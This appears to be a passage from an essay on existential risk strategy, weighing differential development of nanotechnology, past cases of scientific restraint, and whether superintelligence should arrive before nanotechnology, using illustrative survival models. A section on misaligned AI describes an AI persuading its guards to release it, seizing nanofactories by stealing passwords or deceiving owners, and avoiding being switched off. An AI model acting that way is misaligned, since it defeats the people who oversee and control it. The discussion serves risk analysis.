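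Step risks change the result again. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing them would avoid it. If hurrying makes the experiments more dangerous, it raises the total. Suppose that doubling the pace of research quadruples the risk per year, perhaps because laboratories have less time to learn from one another's mistakes. The research takes half as long, so the total risk doubles. A passage from a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that the safest rate of growth may then be finite, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that this rate "may easily be high".

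### Changing the order of arrival

The period of vulnerability depends on the gap between the weapon and the defence, so speeding up or slowing down everything is a crude way to change it. Bostrom therefore proposes differential technological development, which targets that gap. The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar idea in the 1950s. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that prohibiting technology is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age", but reports that he seemed to think a few years of differential development were feasible.

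Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. He thought a discovery that helps attack and defence equally would usually make no difference to security, but would be useful if a responsible country made it first and so increased its lead. This exception could be very broad in practice, because governments tend to regard themselves as responsible. A policy that begins by favouring defence could easily become a reason to try to win an arms race.

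In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would be good overall, even if faster AI were harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller. By the same reasoning, a hundred people would transform the field of defence against nanotechnology, which has one full-time strategist, but would make much less difference if they joined the thousands of chemists and physicists whose work might contribute to an assembler.

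He also warned that, in bioengineering, paying for a safe line of research might lead other funders to move their money to related but riskier work. In nanotechnology, for example, if a charity paid for all the work on sensors, a government might spend its own sensor budget on assemblers.

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues refined the idea in 2022 by distinguishing three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. All three apply to nanotechnology. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could make nanofactories safer by limiting them to a range of products that excludes weapons. Satellites and dust monitors that could detect an outbreak are defences. The nanofactory replaces the free-living assembler, since it offers the same economic benefits without a machine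 that can feed itself in the wild. This replacement has arguably done the most good so far, though it does much less to reduce the danger from war.

Research that helps only the defender is hard to find. The shield that Freitas described would need machines that can move through living tissue and disable other machines, which an attacker would also want. Drexler's plan to test shields against laboratory replicators would require somebody to invent the replicators. Techniques for placing atoms on silicon are too far from use in either attack or defence to favour one side. Heat-sensing satellites, dust monitors and controls on what a nanofactory will make are more clearly defensive, because none of them would help anybody build a replicator. But they are only part of a defence, since a government that detected an outbreak would still need a way to stop it.

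In 2015, Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether there was an inherently defensive technology that could neutralise weapons from nanofactories. Drexler told it that he knew of no technical research agenda for making nanotechnology safe.

### Have scientists ever held back?

The best-known case of voluntary restraint began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, among other things, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.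 The American government issued guidelines the following year.

Scientists appear to have respected the pause. The guidelines bound only researchers with government funding, but Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, notes that privately funded laboratories have also continued to submit their plans for review. But in 1977, scientists in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results.

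Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short pause with a clear way to end it, but much weaker evidence that relinquishment would work. The pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those relied on a few governments for funding. The insulin case suggests that the pause might have broken down if it had continued until commercial rewards were close.

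Mirror life is a closer comparison, because the scientists involved want to prevent the dangerous organism from ever existing. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a warning about mirror-image bacteria published in December 2024, had 38 authors. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards such cells but stopped. The 38 authors recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria or fund attempts to make them unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They thought nobody would be able to make them for at least ten years.

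The warning quickly attracted support. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at an Asilomar meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and again in June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms.

Scientists have found it harder to agree where the prohibition should begin. Mirror-image proteins could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make small ones. A mirror ribosome would let them make larger ones more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to stop before building a mirror ribosome, while others think this would sacrifice valuable research to prevent something still far away.

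Joy and Freitas disagree about nanotechnology in much the same way. The omnivorous replicator corresponds to the mirror bacterium, which hardly anybody wants. The nanofactory corresponds to the mirror ribosome because it would be very useful but would also bring the replicator closer. Mirror life suggests that scientists can agree to rule out the final product while it is still distant and has little commercial value. It does not yet show that they would give up a profitable step on the way, or that the agreement would hold once a laboratory was close to success.

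### Should anyone speed up or slow down the field now?

Open Philanthropy was uncertain in 2015 whether faster progress towards nanotechnology would be desirable, and it wanted anyone who planned to speed up the field to weigh the risks and benefits first. Bostrom, who spoke to it that year, thought faster progress would probably increase existential risk, mainly through arms races and deliberately made replicators.

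80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem in 2022, based largely on Open Philanthropy's report and on work by Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities. The organisation said it was "not sure whether developing atomically precise manufacturing would be good or bad", partly because the new weapons might either add to the danger from nuclear arsenals or replace them with something safer. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at between 20% and 70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4% to 5%, though he stressed that the second estimate was unstable.

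Under this much uncertainty, speeding up is harder to justify than slowing down. Wen, drawing on Snodin's work, argues that faster progress would be very difficult to reverse, so people should learn more about its likely effects before encouraging it. A funder who waits can still support the field in ten years, but could not easily stop a race they had helped to start. This argument is strongest while progress is slow and open enough for outsiders to follow, and would be much weaker if a rival were secretly close to success.

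Even studying nanotechnology might speed its development. If Drexler is right that doubts about feasibility are holding the field back, a philanthropist who funded a convincing feasibility study might remove one of the main obstacles to building nanofactories. 80,000 Hours warns that raising interest in the technology could do harm if the technology is harmful overall. A reader asked whether anyone had weighed this danger before publishing the profile, and was told that someone had. Wen adds that drawing attention to military uses could be particularly harmful.

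A company that owned the important patents might be able to slow the spread of the technology by refusing to license them. But Wen points out that detecting infringement would require expensive microscopes, which makes such patents almost impossible to enforce. Inventors therefore have a reason to keep their methods secret instead of patenting them, and this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see how close anyone is to a working machine.

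80,000 Hours recommended that at least two or three people work full-time on nanotechnology strategy, including on which lines of research would make the technology safer. This seems a sensible use of the present delay, because it costs very little and people who already understood the technology could tell a government which experiments to stop and which sensors to build if progress suddenly became much faster.

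## Should superintelligence come before nanotechnology?

Slowing nanotechnology would also make superintelligence more likely to arrive first. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued for that order, because superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to help them survive superintelligence. Bostrom also concluded that superintelligence should come soon, a separate claim that needs further assumptions.

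### The case for superintelligence first

In his reply to Marlow on 11 January 2001, Yudkowsky argued that humanity would face one risk instead of two if a benevolent superintelligence came before nanotechnology. He thought humanity would have to deal with greater-than-human intelligence "one of these days", whatever happened to nanotechnology, but that a benevolent superintelligence could help people deal with nanotechnology if it came first.

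Bostrom made almost the same case in 2003. He wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so people will probably have to face its risks. Developing it before nanotechnology might spare them the danger of nanotechnology being used in war or terrorism, along with many other risks. He concluded that they should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

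Facing two risks can be safer than facing one, since two risks of 5% combine to a little less than 10%, which is better than a single risk of 20%. Facing fewer risks is a reason to develop superintelligence first only if superintelligence would be about as dangerous whenever it arrived.

Marlow had the opposite preference. He called nanotechnology the biggest risk he could see but wanted it developed anyway, because he thought its advantages were nearly limitless, whereas he expected only disaster from an AI cleverer than people. Yudkowsky answered on 13 January that success with Friendly AI would make nanotechnology easier to handle, while success with nanotechnology would not help with AI, so it did not matter which technology was more dangerous. This is a good answer if people must face both dangers and each is the same size whenever it comes, because then the only reason to prefer one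 order is the help that the first technology gives against the second. But the danger from superintelligence may depend on when it comes.

### What decides the answer

Let s<sub>1</sub> be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity if it comes first, and n<sub>1</sub> the chance that nanotechnology does so afterwards. If nanotechnology comes first, let n<sub>2</sub> be the chance that it destroys humanity, and s<sub>2</sub> the chance that superintelligence destroys the survivors. The chances of surviving both technologies are:

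Superintelligence first: (1 − s<sub>1</sub>)(1 − n<sub>1</sub>)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n<sub>2</sub>)(1 − s<sub>2</sub>)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Assumption | s<sub>1</sub> | n<sub>1</sub> | n<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | Survival, superintelligence first | Survival, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting does not make superintelligence safer | 20% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 56% |
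| Waiting makes it much safer | 40% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| Waiting makes it slightly safer, and nanotechnology is less dangerous | 20% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 81% |
| Superintelligence removes only half the danger from nanotechnology | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% | 68% | 56% |
| Nanotechnology makes later superintelligence more dangerous | 20% | 0% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 42% |

The first two rows have the same assumptions about nanotechnology but opposite answers, because waiting makes superintelligence safer in the second row. If the second row's other figures stay the same, superintelligence should come first only if s<sub>1</sub> is below 37%. In the third row, where nanotechnology is less dangerous, even a small improvement in AI safety reverses the order.

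Yudkowsky's formula for survival, which multiplies the chance that AI comes first by the chance that Friendly AI is possible and the chance that its first builders succeed, is a special case of this model. If a is the chance that superintelligence comes first, the overall chance of survival is:

a(1 − s<sub>1</sub>)(1 − n<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − a)(1 − n<sub>2</sub>)(1 − s<sub>2</sub>)

Setting n<sub>1</sub> to zero and n<sub>2</sub> to 100% gives a(1 − s<sub>1</sub>), which is Yudkowsky's product. His formula therefore rests on an unstated premise that disaster is certain if nanotechnology comes first. Anyone who accepts this should prefer superintelligence first even if it has a 99% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky had reasons for thinking nanotechnology very dangerous, but they don't show whether the chance of disaster is 50% or 100%, and the formula is correct only if it is 100%.

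Changing the order would also gain less than the premise implies. Suppose someone could raise a from 50% to 60%. With n<sub>2</sub> at 100% and the other figures from the first row, the chance of survival would rise from 40% to 48%. With n<sub>2</sub> at 30%, it would rise only from 68% to about 70%. Halving the risk from superintelligence in both orders, with n<sub>2</sub> still at 30%, would raise it from 68% to about 76.5%. Work on AI safety is valuable in either order, so people can support it without settling which technology should come first.

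### Would superintelligence make nanotechnology safe?

In 2014, Bostrom still preferred that superintelligence come first. According to a reader's summary published in 2020, chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence would reduce the existential risk from nanotechnology, but not vice versa. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do and would be better at recognising when a new technology needed precautions.

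This argument is convincing about accidents, but most writers on nanotechnology came to worry more about deliberate attacks, and those depend on who controls the superintelligence. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, including weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". A government that had both might disarm its rivals, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could impose its own values on the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both nanotechnology and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring.

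If several countries had their own superintelligences, they could still have the arms race that Gubrud feared, with superintelligences designing the weapons. The risk n<sub>1</sub> would be close to zero only if one superintelligence, or a group of them working together, could stop everybody else from misusing nanotechnology and wanted to do so for everyone's benefit. Yudkowsky hoped for a system of this kind. But the argument can work even if n<sub>1</sub> is not zero. As the fourth row of the table illustrates, superintelligence only has to remove a good part of the danger, provided that waiting would not have made superintelligence itself much safer.

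### Would waiting make superintelligence safer?

Waiting could make superintelligence more dangerous if nanotechnology arrived first. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to produce computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain. Anyone who owned one could create an AI by brute force, trying huge numbers of possibilities without understanding what they were building. *Superintelligence* similarly argues that better hardware lowers the skill needed to program a "seed AI", one able to improve itself.

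Developers have since obtained enormous computing power from ordinary chips, so very capable AI no longer requires nanotechnology. But those chips fill large data centres, which governments can find and few organisations can afford. If a nanofactory could make equally powerful computers in a workshop, many more people could build a superintelligence, including some who would take no precautions. This remains one of the better reasons not to want nanotechnology first.

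Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload a human mind, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the same mental processes on a computer. He thought developing nanotechnology before superintelligence might therefore help anyone who wanted the first superintelligence to be an improved human mind rather than an artificial one. *Superintelligence* gives three possible advantages of this route: people would understand the system's abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and the move to superhuman intelligence would be slower.

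An upload's human motives do little to guarantee safety. In one scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper, an upload improves its own intelligence so quickly that it gains power over everyone else and remakes the world to suit itself. Before anybody had uploaded a whole mind, the research could also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular person. Bostrom regarded this as unsafe. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he thought mapping the brain's connections was fairly unlikely to lead to uploading but might push AI in the neuromorphic direction. The prospect of uploading is therefore only a weak argument for building nanotechnology first.

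A stronger reason to wait is that researchers could use the time to work on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. Yudkowsky had little reason to value this time in 2001, because he wrote that he thought he already knew how to build a Friendly AI. If he was right, waiting would have gained almost nothing, and s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> would have been about equal. But extra years could help a great deal if nobody yet knows how to build one.

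But a year of delay may do less for safety if it comes early than if it comes late. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models safety research as fairly slow until developers have a system with general human-level abilities (AGI), because until then researchers cannot study the kind of system they need to make safe. He then assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. He recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible and pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety research follows this pattern, a short pause at the end could achieve as much as many earlier years of waiting, and nanotechnology would have less chance to arrive first. The pattern is plausible, but Bostrom assumed it rather than deriving it from data.

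Competition might also prevent a developer from taking the pause. *Superintelligence* warns that a race between projects would reduce spending on safety and make cooperation harder. A company that was only a month ahead might deploy its system rather than spend a year testing it. Telling people that superintelligence must arrive before some other disaster could make such a race worse, and so increase s<sub>1</sub>, the risk that the argument assumes is acceptable.

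Finally, to survive nanotechnology, governments would probably have had to learn to inspect small laboratories and restrain one another. They could use the same inspectors to control dangerous AI projects, which would reduce s<sub>2</sub>. Yudkowsky was right that an active shield cannot build a Friendly AI, but the institutions that built and ran the shield might stop people from building an unfriendly one. This advantage would depend on those institutions not being oppressive themselves, and people would have to take the risk n<sub>2</sub> to obtain it.

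### Nanotechnology in the hands of a misaligned AI

A misaligned superintelligence, whose goals differed from the ones its builders intended, could itself use nanotechnology against them. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose main goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He thought that even an AI confined to a single computer might persuade the people guarding it to let it out.

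Nanotechnology could supply such an AI with weapons, including the replicators that Yudkowsky later described. It could also make the AI independent of people. An AI that killed everybody today would have nobody to run power stations and repair computers. If it had nanofactories that could copy themselves and make machines of every kind, it would no longer need people for this work.

This danger belongs in s<sub>1</sub>, since it comes from the superintelligence's goals. Adding it to n<sub>1</sub> as well would count it twice. Because of this danger, developing superintelligence first does not always spare people from nanotechnology. A benevolent AI would be a powerful defence against other people's replicators, but a misaligned one may expose people to better-designed replicators much earlier than they would otherwise have faced any.

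A misaligned AI would probably be more dangerous if nanotechnology already existed. It could take over working nanofactories, perhaps by stealing passwords or deceiving their owners. If nobody had built any, the AI would have to develop them, and if this took years of laboratory work, people might notice and switch the AI off. Defences built against human attackers could partly offset the added danger, but a shield made of trillions of computer-controlled machines would be an obvious target for the AI to seize.

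People who doubt that anyone can build Drexler's machines should therefore think a superintelligence somewhat less dangerous, but not safe. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might also persuade people to serve its goals, and a clever enough AI could use engineered diseases or ordinary robots instead of nanotechnology.

### Why not delay both?

Superintelligence is safer in the second row of the table because researchers had more time, which they could also have had without nanotechnology. Suppose that people delay both technologies until the risk from superintelligence has fallen from 40% to 10%, then build superintelligence first. If other disasters have a 5% chance of destroying humanity during the delay, the total chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, compared with 60% or 63% without the delay.

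Yudkowsky considered this option in 2001 and rejected it. He thought the world's networked computers were already powerful enough to run an AI, so stopping progress would not be enough. People would have to move the whole world backwards and keep it there forever, "or else some other generation just winds up facing the same problem". The difficulty of enforcing such a reversal is a serious objection. His point about later generations is weaker, because a generation that understood alignment would be better placed to face the problem.

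The example also shows that the order argument does not by itself support building superintelligence quickly. If nanotechnology were certain to arrive in 2075, a superintelligence built in 2070 would be early enough, and its builders would have 40 more years to make it safe than if they had built it in 2030. People who did not know when nanotechnology would arrive would have some reason to finish early, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely nanotechnology is to arrive soon.

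Bostrom describes a model from 2021 by an author named Binder, which weighs the steady danger of waiting against the single danger of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as it would reduce the chance of surviving until then. If the risk from superintelligence falls at a steady rate k, and other dangers carry an annual risk h that a safe superintelligence would remove, people should launch when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to:

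h / (h + k)

This table assumes that the risk begins at 40% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year.

| Annual risk from other dangers | Best delay | Risk from superintelligence at launch | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37 years | 1% | 95% |
| 1% | 15 years | 9% | 78% |
| 5% | 2 years | 33% | 61% |

Launching immediately gives a 60% chance of survival in every row, so hurrying makes sense only if other dangers are very large or safety research is making no progress.

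Nanotechnology probably contributes little to the annual risk at present. Snodin's estimate of a 4% to 5% chance that it would arrive by 2040 is equivalent to less than 0.3% a year. If its arrival had a 30% chance of causing extinction, it would add less than 0.1% a year to the risk of waiting. On these figures, fear of nanotechnology would justify launching superintelligence a few decades from now, but not in the next few years. But the estimate is unstable, and it could become badly out of date if AI less capable than superintelligence sped up nanotechnology. Pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers would also add to h.

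*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a less cautious conclusion from a similar comparison. Its writer was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. The post argues that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, because it could encourage such people to launch sooner.

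Delaying both technologies also has practical problems. Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could go wrong. Research might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and enforcing the pause might require controls powerful enough to make the world more totalitarian. If computers kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. Nanotechnology would make this last problem much worse, because a long pause on AI alone could let nanotechnology arrive first and supply the computers for an uncontrolled burst of AI development. People who want neither technology soon would have to monitor both, although for now nanotechnology is advancing slowly enough that they would have to restrain only AI.

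### How Yudkowsky turned against building superintelligence

In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote in 1996, Yudkowsky extrapolated the growth of computing speeds to a sudden explosion of machine intelligence in 2021, and said he would like to bring it about sooner. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, recalls that around 2000 Yudkowsky seemed more excited than frightened. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky hoped to solve Friendly AI himself before anyone else built an unfriendly AI.

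According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky then became increasingly aware of how hard this was. He would have to define friendliness to humans and ensure that an AI kept its friendly goals as it became far more intelligent than its makers. He also began to doubt whether people reason well enough to do the work. Goertzel's account is a personal impression, and he was a critic who thought that Yudkowsky and Bostrom often treated the worst case as though they had shown it was likely. But Yudkowsky's later position agrees with Goertzel's account.

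In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reports that they want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if people built it with anything like present knowledge. The ban would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

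In his 2001 formula, Yudkowsky put the risk of extinction at 100% if nanotechnology came first and lower if AI did. He later put the risk from AI itself close to 100%. He could still be just as worried about nanotechnology, but on this view superintelligence is no longer a remedy. If both technologies would almost certainly kill everyone, the only hope is to delay both, which he rejected in 2001.

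He must also have changed his mind about how useful it is to stop. The ban would have to last until people could solve a problem they had failed to solve for decades. He used to object that a later generation would face the same problem, but leaving it to them is now part of the plan. Nanotechnology could undermine the ban by making powerful computers cheap and easy to hide, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor nanofactories as well as data centres.

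### What became of "as soon as possible"?

Bostrom's views changed less, although the reasons he gave for speed changed a great deal. His 2003 recommendation was meant to minimise existential risk. In another paper that year, he showed that even very long delays to technology could in theory be worthwhile if they reduced that risk, as he notes in 2026. The two papers are consistent if he believed in 2003 that delaying superintelligence would not reduce the risk overall.

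By 2014 Bostrom was more cautious about speed. He still wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology, but according to the summary of *Superintelligence*, he considered rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable for humanity's long-term future unless other existential threats were large. A year later, he told Open Philanthropy that within AI, faster progress in safety research would most clearly reduce existential risk. He also listed better computing hardware, and the faster AI it might bring, among the existential risks of nanotechnology, which suggests that he did not simply want superintelligence as soon as possible.

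Bostrom's 2026 paper is much more favourable to speed, but it considers only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it succeeded and cured ageing. An immediate launch would increase their average remaining life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

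When Bostrom includes safety research in his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Launching early makes more sense if that research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in his model is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the present risk is close to this level, so part of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how dangerous superintelligence is rather than how much risk people should accept.

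We therefore cannot tell from the paper whether Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 2003. Someone who also counts future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss than the remaining years of people now alive, and would accept much less risk. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for later work that "might never get done". One reader objected in the comments that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more complete one.

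In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This fairly describes the paper's general tendency but omits the pause that Bostrom recommends before deployment.

Bostrom wrote the 2026 paper partly to answer people who want to pause AI development or halt it permanently. Nanotechnology gives little reason to oppose a short pause. Even if superintelligence should come first, it would probably still arrive well before nanofactories after a delay of several years, because nobody is known to be close to building one.
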